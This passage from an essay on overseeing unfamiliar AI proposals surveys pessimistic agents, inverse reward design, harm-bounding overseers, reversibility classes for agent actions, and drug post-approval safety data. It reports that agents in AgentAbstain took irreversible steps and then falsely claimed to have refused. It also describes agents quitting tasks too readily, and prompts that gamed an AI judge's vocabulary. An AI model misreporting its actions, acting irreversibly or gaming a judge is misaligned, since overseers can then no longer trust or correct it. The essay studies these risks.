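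An agent like this would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a person or an existing policy that people consider safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or that worst-case value is zero, the agent lets the mentor choose. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor approaches zero.

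Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For an event E, it considers a model that matches the true world exactly until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. If w is the probability that the agent initially assigns to this gloomy model, the chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/w

The proof works because nothing the agent observes before E can distinguish the gloomy model from the truth. Any evidence against one counts equally against the other, and evidence rarely makes the truth very improbable. So if β is close enough to 1, the gloomy model stays in the set and makes causing E look worthless, and the agent does something else or turns to the mentor.

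The designers never have to describe E or know that it is dangerous, but they have to set β very high. If w is one in a million and they want at most a 1% chance of E, they need β = 0.99999999. More complicated events usually have a smaller w, so any given β protects against some events and not others.

The proof applies to any event E that has never happened, whether good or bad, so it also implies that the agent won't produce the first cure for a disease. The agent can still outdo its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

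The guarantee doesn't cover events that the mentor causes, which is a serious gap in a case like Freon, where the mentor might have been Midgley. It also doesn't cover events with a precedent. By 1940, releasing Freon had a long precedent and no visible ill effects. A release of a million tons a year would still have been unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent might have stopped short of that.

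Nobody can run this agent on a realistic problem. Cohen and Hutter say the calculation is manageable only if the collection of models is very simple, and they offer the agent as a guide for practical approximations. The theorem also assumes that the collection includes the true model of the world.

### Treating the reward as evidence

A designer can also describe the goal badly because the AI will meet things she never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass, so her reward favours dirt and leaves out lava. A robot that follows this reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

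Their method has the robot treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, given the terrain she had in mind. They assume that she probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment. Write w* for the weights in her true reward, w̃ for the weights she wrote down, and φ̃ for the average features of the robot's path (such as steps on grass) when it follows w̃ in training. Then

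P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(b · w*ᵀφ̃)

where b reflects how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around to give a probability for each possible w*:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(b · w*ᵀφ̃) / Z(w*)

Here Z(w*) adds up the exponential term over all the rewards Alice might have written. The training environment contained no lava, so the feature for lava is zero in φ̃. Every weight on lava then fits her choice equally well, so the robot learns nothing about lava from that choice, though it learns a good deal about dirt and grass.

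The robot has to use that uncertainty when it plans. If it maximises the average reward, and lava is as likely to be good as bad, lava averages to zero and the robot drives through it. In the method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot instead samples a set of possible weights and judges each step by the weights that give it the lowest reward. If the samples put lava at −10, 0 and +10, the robot treats it as −10 and goes around.

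They tested this on small maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square, and Alice's reward came from a regression on examples of the terrain she knew. The robot still largely avoided the lava. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to interpret behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements, so it was harder to find a reward that fitted the behaviour and to estimate that reward's uncertainty.

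Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, just as an impact measure needs a baseline. A robot that compares each path with its starting position tends to stay put when it is unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing each path with the average features from training, which led the robot to look for routes like those it already knew.

They acknowledge that this caution has a drawback. A robot that avoids lava because it has never seen any will also avoid "a giant pot of gold", since its samples for the gold would also be −10, 0 and +10. They expect the eventual solution to involve asking the designer about such cases.

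Some ways of measuring risk can make the loss larger. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes planners that choose actions whose possible rewards vary little, and others that maximise the worst-case reward. Suppose a new option is worth either 10 or 20 and a familiar one is worth exactly 5. The worst-case planner takes the new option because its worst outcome, 10, is still better than 5. A planner that considers only variation takes the familiar option, even though the new one is certain to be better.

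### Bounding the probability of harm

All three methods build caution into the AI that acts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues instead want a separate system to estimate the chance of harm and block an action if that chance is too high. The estimate depends on which theory of the world is true, which is unknown. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives bounds on the chance of harm that hold despite this uncertainty.

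The system considers a list of theories, and the true one starts with probability P*. For any small number δ, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the evidence never pushes the true theory below δP*. When that holds, the real probability that an action causes harm is at most

the largest value, over all theories i, of P(i) · P(harm | i) / (δP*)

where P(i) is the current probability of theory i. A second result removes the weak theories from consideration. If the system keeps every theory above a cutoff smaller than δP*, the true theory is in the set with the same confidence, so the real chance of harm is no higher than the worst prediction in the set. This is Cohen and Hutter's max-min idea applied to harm alone.

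Suppose P* is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so δP* is 0.0005. Under one theory, a new solvent will certainly poison the wells. If evidence has reduced that theory's probability to 0.00001, it contributes only 0.02 to the bound. If its probability is still 0.001, it contributes 2, which makes the bound useless because a probability can't exceed 1, and a cautious overseer refuses the solvent. The overseer approves familiar actions more readily because experience has usually refuted the theories that predict disaster, whereas it has not yet ruled them out for unfamiliar actions.

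P* causes the most trouble in practice. Nobody knows it, and a list of theories long enough to be sure of containing the truth will usually give the truth a tiny probability. A chemist's list in 1930 would have been short but would have left out the chlorine reaction that destroys ozone. A list of every computable theory would have included that reaction, but at such a low probability that the bound would have blocked almost every action.

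*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) includes this kind of check in a larger proposal called Scientist AI. The system would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, and it could veto the actions of other AIs.

### Telling an agent to quit

Language-model agents don't do these calculations, but developers can tell them to stop when unsure. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), with 12 models on 144 tasks involving simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. In one example, a user asks the agent to send all his Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. An agent with no option to quit sends the money to the first address, while an agent given a detailed instruction to quit when unsure stops and asks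 which one he meant.

Another model scored each run for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Merely mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Telling it that it must quit if it could not rule out bad consequences or needed more information to act safely raised safety by 0.40 and reduced helpfulness by only 0.03.

That small average loss conceals a split between the models. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Among the six open models, most of which rarely quit, helpfulness rose slightly. The individual results vary even more:

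| Model | Quit rate | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly. This is plausible, since most of the models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with. A more capable agent would lose more helpfulness by quitting. Part of the safety gain comes from the scoring, because an agent that quits before doing anything risky receives full marks.

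The tasks were ambiguous, but they weren't new. An instruction to quit when in doubt only works if the agent has doubts. An agent can notice that a note contains two addresses, but it may not notice that a solvent could behave in groundwater in a way no one has described.

### The victims of refusal

Every rule in this family rejects good options along with bad ones, which harms the people the good options would have helped. The best-known version of this objection comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His *Laws of Fear* (2005) considers the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires governments to act against a possible danger to health or the environment even without proof. Sunstein argues that the principle gives no guidance, because precautions carry dangers of their own and the principle forbids those too. A regulator that approves drugs slowly protects some patients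 from harmful drugs but deprives others of drugs that would have saved them. Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable only because people notice some risks and overlook the rest.

His objection applies directly to the choice of a trusted default. In 1930 the familiar refrigerants were toxic or flammable and were already hurting people. A quantilizer or a pessimistic agent that refused Freon would have kept those gases in people's kitchens. These methods don't count that harm against refusing, because it is part of the normal state of affairs.

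Refusals are also hard to evaluate afterwards. If an overseer approves a harmful battery, somebody may eventually trace the damage back to it, but if she rejects a good one, nobody finds out what it would have done. An overseer who learns only from her visible mistakes will therefore tend to become too cautious.

The main reply is that some mistakes are permanent, so a small risk that is worth taking once can be ruinous if taken repeatedly. In the example with three world models, the new option was worth 0.87 on average and the familiar one 0.5. If the bad outcome merely wastes one turn, an agent that faces many such choices should take the new option every time. But if the bad outcome ends everything, and each new option carries a separate 3% chance of it, the agent has about a 5% chance of surviving 100 such choices.

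Sunstein accepts a version of this in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), where he defends special precautions against irreversible harm. He draws on option value, an idea the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced in 1974. An overseer who refuses an option can usually approve it later, but she can't always undo an approval. Attainable utility preservation, which penalises an AI for changing what it can still achieve, reflects a similar concern.

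Suppose a new solvent brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 30 if it is not, with a 20% chance that it is unsafe. Approving it now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, which is better than rejecting it for good. But if waiting a year would show whether it is safe and reduce the benefit to 9, waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. Now suppose that, if the solvent proved unsafe, the factory could stop using it after a year, having lost only 3. Approving it now is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4, slightly more than waiting, because the decision can be reversed, even though the solvent is just as likely to be unsafe.

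This supports a narrower rule than holding back from everything unfamiliar. The overseer should be most cautious about options that are both unfamiliar and hard to undo, and she can't tell which options are hard to undo from familiarity alone. Sunstein also points out that waiting, like acting, can cause irreversible losses. For example, a patient may die while a regulator waits for more evidence.

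Waiting is useful only if it produces information, and for many options most of the information comes from using them. Lovelock could track CFCs across the Atlantic only because industry had already released them. If people had refused Freon for another forty years, chemists might have learned more about ozone, but they would have had no Freon in the air to measure.

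## The case for trying options on a small scale and correcting them

If people learn most about an option by using it, an overseer can try it on a small scale first. She might approve one small battery plant instead of fifty, test the wells around it for a few years, and close it if they contain the solvent. People who hold the fifth position accept that she will approve some harmful options. They want each mistake to be small and reversible, so that people can learn from experience about side effects that no review would have revealed.

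### Low-stakes settings

The clearest statement of this idea in alignment research is Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* (2021). A setting is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions, and only its average behaviour over a long period matters. That period has to be much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the AI. Developers then don't have to anticipate difficult decisions. The AI may do badly for a while in new situations, but retraining on them changes its behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

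Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost compared with any alternative, assuming that the AI decides well from then on. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers have retrained the AI on what it just did. Christiano's goal is that after T decisions, the AI's total loss relative to an aligned AI is at most on the order of

ρk√T

This total grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks. Ignoring constant factors, if a decision can lose at most 1 unit and retraining lags by 10 decisions, the total loss is about 1,000 over the first 10,000 decisions (0.1 each) and about 10,000 over the first million (0.01 each). If a single decision can lose a million units, the total for the first 10,000 decisions rises to a billion, and the guarantee is worthless. Christiano can prove the bound only for models simpler than neural networks, though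 he expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

He presents low stakes as a simplified problem to solve first, and leaves catastrophes for separate work. He also admits that training can't use the true value of each decision, partly because the relevant feedback may take years to arrive. He thinks an AI could cause enormous trouble even if every big change had to be spread over thousands of days, because things could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces" that nobody understood. Retraining wouldn't correct those changes, because nobody would recognise them as mistakes.

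### What a trial has to get right

Starting with a small battery plant protects the town only if the harm appears during the trial, somebody is testing the wells for this particular solvent, and the overseer can reverse the damage. Closing the plant would stop further leaks but wouldn't clean the wells.

The trial must also resemble full use. *Will It Scale?*, from Issues in Science and Technology, discusses why promising social programmes disappoint when governments expand them, and points out that the people in a successful trial may differ greatly from the general population. Similarly, a company that runs its pilot plant on dry ground with its most careful staff learns little about how its fiftieth plant might perform on a flood plain.

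### No harm in a thousand uses

A trial that meets all these conditions can still miss a rare harm. Suppose each use of an option independently has probability p of causing a serious accident. The chance that n uses pass without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 0.05 when p is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed no deaths or even no complications in their keyhole operations. Under this rule, if a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is more than 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is 3/n.

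| Trial uses with no serious harm | Upper limit on the rate | Possible cases in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |

Even 1,000 uses without serious harm are still consistent with a rate of up to 3,000 serious cases per million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. To bring that upper limit down to three per million, the overseer would need a million uses without serious harm, which would make the trial as large as the use it was supposed to protect.

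When an AI proposes many options, more harmful ones will pass a small trial by chance. An option that causes serious harm in 3 of every 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of causing none in a 1,000-use trial. If the AI submits 1,000 such options, about 50 will pass. The overseer can reduce the problem by running a new trial of those 50, which only two or three would pass.

### Costs that appear only at scale

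The rule of three assumes that each use is as risky in the trial as it will be later. That assumption is false for some harms, and repeating a small trial won't reveal them.

Small trials can miss harms that build up over time. A trial of a few thousand CFC refrigerators, for example, would not have shown any loss of ozone. Similarly, if 1% of the solvent in the ground breaks down each year, a pilot plant that runs for one year at a hundredth of the planned output leaves behind about a ten-thousandth of what would eventually collect under full production.

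Some side effects begin only above a threshold. A river might break down a factory's waste harmlessly until the waste reaches a tenth of the planned amount. A trial at a hundredth of the planned amount would then show no harm, even if it were repeated on a thousand such rivers.

A harmful side effect can also depend on how other people respond. The economist Mushfiq Mobarak gave Vox (2018) the example of an aid programme that gives away goats. Giving one family a goat has almost no effect on the market, but if everybody gets one, the prices of goats and goat milk fall. Families who were supposed to live by selling milk may then earn too little.

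An overseer can expand use in stages and check for harm at each one. This works for harm that begins only above some threshold of use, if the harm appears promptly. But if use doubles every year and the harm takes five years to show, use will be 32 times what it was when the damage began by the time anyone sees it. Those five years are the delay k in Christiano's formula, and at this growth rate each year of delay doubles the size of the mistake.

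Small trials are more useful when they measure the causes of harm as well as the harm itself. For example, tests at the pilot plant can reveal that the solvent breaks down by only 1% a year. Someone then has to work out from that rate what a century of solvent would do to a town, because the pilot is too short to show this directly.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, engineers could have changed its design easily, but nobody could foresee the air pollution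 or the trouble with leaded petrol. People now know about these problems, but so much else depends on cars that change is difficult.

Collingridge thought attempts to improve prediction would fail. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and eliminate its costs at little expense. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists his signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. Many small power stations leave more options open than a few huge ones, though they lose the economies of scale. When nobody knew what a correction would cost, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money would be lost if the decision was wrong.

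Croy objects that this advice needs the foresight Collingridge says people lack. If nobody in 1908 could anticipate air pollution, nobody could estimate what it would cost to monitor or correct. Developers therefore couldn't tell which design would be easiest to correct, or how much to spend on making it correctable. Collingridge answered that people can judge a system's flexibility by how quickly and cheaply it responds to adjustment, without knowing how it will affect its surroundings. Croy replies that this still doesn't show the flexibility is worth its price, since the mistakes may turn out to be trivial. He would keep some easily corrected options among those under development, and accept less flexible ones when a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS cure.

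The legal scholar Edward Parson checked the dilemma against forty years of experience in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. He found that governments managed many new technologies well because the harm came from known flows of material or energy through familiar mechanisms. Regulation usually lagged behind and then caught up. The hardest cases involved a newly discovered mechanism, such as smog from car exhaust or the build-up of fat-soluble chemicals in animals. Parson therefore expects the novelty of the mechanism to predict difficulty and delay better than the novelty of the technology. He also cautions that catching up late counts as success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible change happens in the meantime.

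### Sorting an AI agent's actions by reversibility

Correction should be easiest in software, where people can save a copy before making a change. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing outside | Act freely |
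| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without permission |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that AI agents can use and put 115 in R4.

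They then tested whether some of the undo steps worked. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, and somebody later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the later work, in all four versions of the test file. In another, an agent created a table in a database, and a new row was added to it before the undo. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the new row. A check that compared only the database's state before the agent's change and after the undo would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

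A subtler failure occurred in Git, a system that tracks versions of files. Waghmare and Sufi had labelled saving a set of changes in Git as R1 because there is a standard way to undo it. The undo usually worked, but it lost the record of the merge if the user was partway through merging two versions.

The labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools, and his ratings matched the draft labels for only 75. He gave 67 of the others a higher class. Even the matches are weak evidence that the labels are correct, because he helped write the study and mostly approved ratings that an AI suggested.

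Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the rules would have triggered 1,904 permission requests, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. In runs with a planted attack, their rules flagged all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could identify, while the simple rule flagged 18. The entire difference came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. Nobody reran the agents to see what they would have done after a pause, and Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that their system reduces harm in practice.

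*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that, before an agent takes an action, searches for a sequence of steps that would undo it. People write down in advance which actions reverse which others and how completely. Each undo step gets a score from 0 to 1, and the sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The program blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

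Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the stronger models' scores often fell. One model's score on the shop tasks dropped from 0.383 to 0.173. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the blocking prevented. They also stress that finding an undo sequence doesn't prove it would work.

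Checks like these have to come before the action. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, some agents took an irreversible step and then claimed to have refused.

### Judging reversibility in advance

An overseer who relies on trials needs to know before each one that she can undo it. Christiano's formula requires someone to assign a value to ρ.

According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), people can calculate before an AI agent begins a task what share of its actions will be reversible, because that depends on the agent's tools. This is reasonable for a fixed set of familiar tools, although the Git example shows that a documented undo can have exceptions. The calculation is harder when actions have effects outside the computer. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences instead of by the command, because restoring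 a file on one machine doesn't recall software that a company has already released. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a design for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It marks the steps that can't be undone, so that users don't assume a rollback button covers everything.

Waghmare and Sufi's classifier puts any action that isn't on the list in R4. This is cautious, but it amounts to the fourth position's rule of holding back whatever is unfamiliar. The agent can't try a promising new action, even on a small scale, until a person approves it, and that person still has to judge whether anyone could reverse the action.

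She may be able to judge this without knowing what the harm would be. A chemist who finds that a solvent breaks down slowly and moves quickly through soil knows that a leak would be hard to reverse, even if he doesn't know whether the solvent is dangerous. Collingridge's warning signs are also visible early, since anyone can see before a plant opens that it is huge and expensive. It is harder to predict how much people will come to depend on something. Once fifty towns rely on battery plants for jobs, closing the plants is a political problem as well as a technical one.

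The overseer can also test the undo as part of the trial, much as Waghmare and Sufi did with files and databases. Before approving the battery plant, she could have engineers release a little solvent into a lined pit and try to remove it all. If they fail, she has found the problem with little harm done. If they succeed, she still doesn't know that they could clean up after fifty plants, because both the harm and the difficulty of cleaning it up can grow with scale, and a crew that can empty a test pit in a day may never be able to clean an aquifer.

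## Whether unfamiliar options carry more undetected harm

Someone might hold back an untried solvent for either of two reasons. New solvents may be poisonous more often than old ones, or they may be poisonous just as often but safety tests miss the poison more often. The second reason is enough to justify extra caution, even if the first is false.

### When the check is weaker

Suppose an AI submits 1,000 proposals. Half are of a kind the overseer knows well, and the rest are of a kind she has never seen. In each group, one in ten has a serious flaw. Her review catches 90% of the flaws in the familiar proposals but only 40% of those in the unfamiliar ones, and she never rejects a sound proposal.

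| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 500 | 500 |
| Seriously flawed | 50 | 50 |
| Flawed and rejected | 45 | 20 |
| Flawed and approved | 5 | 30 |
| All approved | 455 | 480 |
| Flawed share of those approved | 1.1% | 6.3% |

An approved proposal of the unfamiliar kind is nearly six times as likely to be flawed, although the two groups were equally good to begin with. In general, if a share p of proposals is flawed and the review catches a share c of the flaws, the flawed share of the approved proposals is

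p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If the review also caught 90% of the flaws in unfamiliar proposals, 40% of those proposals would have to be flawed to produce the same 6.3%. At the original, lower catch rate, unfamiliar proposals could be flawed less often than familiar ones before review and still be flawed more often after it. If only 5% of them were flawed, 3.1% of those approved would still have flaws.

The overseer's records would wrongly suggest that unfamiliar proposals have fewer flaws, because she rejected only 20 of them, compared with 45 familiar ones. She catches only 40% of the flaws in unfamiliar proposals, but to discover this she would have to follow proposals after approval or have someone plant flaws for her to find.

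The 40% is invented, but there is reason to expect some drop, because reviewers learn where to look from mistakes they have seen before. This is why Bowkis and colleagues worry about "alien mistakes". The opposite may also happen, since an overseer may study a strange proposal closely and approve a routine one with little scrutiny. Both effects depend on whether the proposal is new to the overseer.

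### Options that have survived use

Untried options may carry more undetected harm than familiar ones, because people have used the familiar ones for years and dropped many of the bad ones. Suppose inventors produce 100 options, 10 of them seriously flawed. Over twenty years, eight of the flaws come to light and people abandon those options. Of the 92 that remain, two are flawed, or 2.2%. A new batch of 100 from the same inventors would still contain 10 flawed options, or 10%. The new batch has a higher rate because people haven't yet used it long enough to find the flaws, even though the inventors are no more reckless than before.

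Evidence from medicines offers some support for the idea that unfamiliar options carry more undetected harm. *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* examines drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 1990 to 2004. Drugs that had been on sale abroad for longer before American approval had fewer safety problems afterwards, apparently because doctors and regulators had learned from their use abroad.

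But long use weeds out only the harms that people notice, trace to their cause and care enough to act on. By 1970 Freon had survived forty years of use, and the toxic refrigerants before it had lasted because there was nothing better. A long record is therefore least reassuring about slow, widespread harms, which are also the ones a pre-approval check is most likely to miss.

### Errors close to home

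Some technical safeguards measure unfamiliarity by how far an AI's behaviour has moved from a trusted starting point, and assume that a check on that behaviour becomes less reliable as the distance grows. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that distance is not a general measure of error, because a score can be badly wrong about behaviour the AI already shows.

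His counterexample has an AI that gives one of three answers, each a third of the time. All three are worthless, but a faulty scorer gives the second answer 1 and the others 0. The AI's average score is therefore 1/3 when it should be zero. Now compare two changes to its behaviour:

- It gives the first answer 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. The average overrating falls to 0.15.
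- It gives the second answer 40% of the time, the first still a third of the time, and the third a little less than before. The average overrating rises to 0.40.

The usual measure of distance here is KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. It is 0.280 for the first change and 0.013 for the second, so the AI moved about twenty times as far in the first case, yet its error was much smaller.

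Distance still limits how much worse the error can get. If the scorer's error on any single output lies within a range of width M, and d is the KL divergence, the average overrating can change by at most

M√(d/2)

In the example M is 1, so the limit is 0.37 for the first change and 0.08 for the second. The actual changes were a fall of 0.18 and a rise of 0.07. But the limit applies only to the change, not to the initial overrating of 1/3.

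A second calculation by Wahi shows that the result depends heavily on which outputs the scorer overrates. He takes five possible outputs with an average true value of 0.31 and applies a method that seeks the highest score but can make only restricted changes. The true value rises to 0.60 when the scorer overrates two outputs that the AI rarely produces, but falls to 0.04 when the scorer mainly overrates a worthless output that the AI already produces half the time. In the second case, the score still climbs to 0.87. These calculations are exact, but they use made-up numbers and no language model. Wahi also describes a working system in which revised instructions copied vocabulary that an AI judge favoured. The judge's pass rate for the model's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

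This is a good argument against using distance as the only alarm, but a weaker one against the claim that overseers miss more flaws in proposals new to them. An overseer who sees the same worthless answer a third of the time has many chances to notice it and repair the scorer, whereas she may see a rare answer once or never. Repetition doesn't help if she can't see the results, as was the case with CFCs. Whether she catches fewer flaws in unfamiliar proposals has to be measured.

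### How often drug approval misses a harm

Medicine is one of the few fields where anyone has counted the harms that were missed at first. A drug's maker has to show in trials that it works before it goes on sale, but many of its harms surface only later, partly because the trials are too small. Fugh-Berman (2010), in *Prescribing Evidence*, notes that required safety studies may include only 100 to 300 patients. By the rule of three, a serious side effect that appears in none of 300 patients could still affect as many as one patient in 100. The length of trials is also a problem, because patients may take a drug for decades. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, concluded that trials include too few people to establish the safety of medicines intended for long-term use.

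*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and public safety communications. The 123 events, only three of them withdrawals, affected 71 drugs, or 32%. Half of the affected drugs had their first event at least 4.2 years after approval.

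A newer and larger study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), gives a somewhat lower figure. Of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, 130 (23.2%) had a later safety action of these kinds over a median of 12.1 years.

Every drug in these two studies was new, so they show that a careful official review often misses something, but not whether it misses more in the most original drugs. Downing and colleagues could, however, compare the circumstances of approval. Events were 2.2 times as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on preliminary signs of benefit, and 1.9 times as frequent among drugs it approved close to its own deadline. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, possibly because the easiest cases go through fastest. Thin evidence and rushed decisions weaken a review,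 so these results fit the idea that missed harm depends on the review as well as on the drug.

### Whether more original drugs do worse

In *Post-approval safety issues with innovative drugs*, Mol, Arnardottir and colleagues (2013) graded the 279 new drugs approved through the European Union's central procedure from 1999 to 2011 by how innovative each was. They counted a withdrawal or an urgent letter warning doctors of a new danger as a serious safety issue. The hazard ratio in the last column compares the rate at which drugs in each grade had their first such issue with the rate for non-innovative drugs, which is set at 1.

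| Grade | Drugs | With a serious issue | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important innovation | 59 | 15 (25%) | 1.76 (0.82–3.77) |
| Moderate innovation | 63 | 13 (21%) | 1.61 (0.76–3.41) |
| Modest innovation | 34 | 8 (24%) | 1.25 (0.51–3.06) |
| Non-innovative | 123 | 17 (14%) | 1 |

Before adjustment, the time to a drug's first safety issue differed significantly between innovation grades (p = 0.036), but the trend in the simple percentages was not quite significant (p = 0.06). After adjustment, no grade differed significantly from the non-innovative drugs. Mol and colleagues concluded that greater innovation was "not clearly related" to more safety issues.

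That is a fair reading, but it isn't evidence that the risks are equal. Only 53 drugs had an issue, so the estimates are very rough. For important innovations, the interval runs from an 18% lower rate to nearly four times the rate. The three ratios rise with the grade of innovation, as one would expect if novelty mattered, but three imprecise numbers can fall into that order by chance.

The American data are more complicated. *Post‐marketing safety‐related regulatory actions on first‐in‐class drugs* (Ikeda, Kaneko and Narukawa, 2020) compared 84 first-in-class drugs, meaning those that worked by a new mechanism, with 180 other new drugs, all approved from 2003 to 2013. Ikeda's thesis on the same drugs, *Postmarketing Risk Evaluation of First-in-class Drugs in the U.S.*, gives the details. In all, 51.2% of the first-in-class drugs and 52.2% of the others were withdrawn or received an important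 new warning.

A difference appeared only when the researchers excluded warnings about allergies and liver injury, which are hard to link to how a drug works, and warnings prompted by a problem with a related drug. After these exclusions, 42.9% of the first-in-class drugs had a warning or withdrawal, compared with 26.7% of the others. The odds were 2.06 times as high for first-in-class drugs, and 1.87 times as high (95% interval 1.06–3.31) after adjustment for the type of drug, the length of the review and accelerated approval.

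First-in-class drugs and other drugs did equally badly when all harms missed at approval are counted, including class effects. Ikeda takes the result without class effects as proof that first-in-class drugs are riskier, but excluding them favours that conclusion. A drug with a new mechanism has few or no relatives, so it is unlikely to receive a warning because of them. The odds of such a warning were only a third as high for first-in-class drugs.

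The pattern suggests that familiar drugs may have hidden harms about as often as unfamiliar ones, but that more people are in a position to discover them. When similar drugs already exist, the patients taking them may reveal a new drug's dangers, so a warning can be added to its label before its own patients are hurt. For a first-in-class drug, that evidence has to come from its own patients.

The economist Mary Olson counted injuries instead of warnings and reached a firmer conclusion. *Are novel drugs more risky for patients than less novel drugs?* (Olson, 2004) found that novel drugs given priority review by the FDA carried a greater risk of serious adverse reactions, meaning those that led to hospitalization or death, than standard drugs of the same period. *The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) examined drugs approved from 1990 to 2001 and again found more serious reactions among novel drugs,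 after adjusting for how widely each drug was used and for patients' age, sex and medical conditions. The adjustment for use makes this stronger evidence than a raw count, though doctors may be quicker to report a bad reaction to a drug they don't know.

### What else could explain the difference

Drugs with new mechanisms often go to sicker patients. Regulators accept less evidence when a disease is deadly and the alternatives are poor, so these drugs may have more undiscovered harms for reasons unrelated to their mechanisms. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69.2%) later had a safety action, counting ordinary new warnings. Only 22 of the 52 were first in class, so at least 14 of the other 30 also had a safety action. Evidently, many drugs approved early for serious illnesses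 get later warnings, whether or not their mechanism is new.

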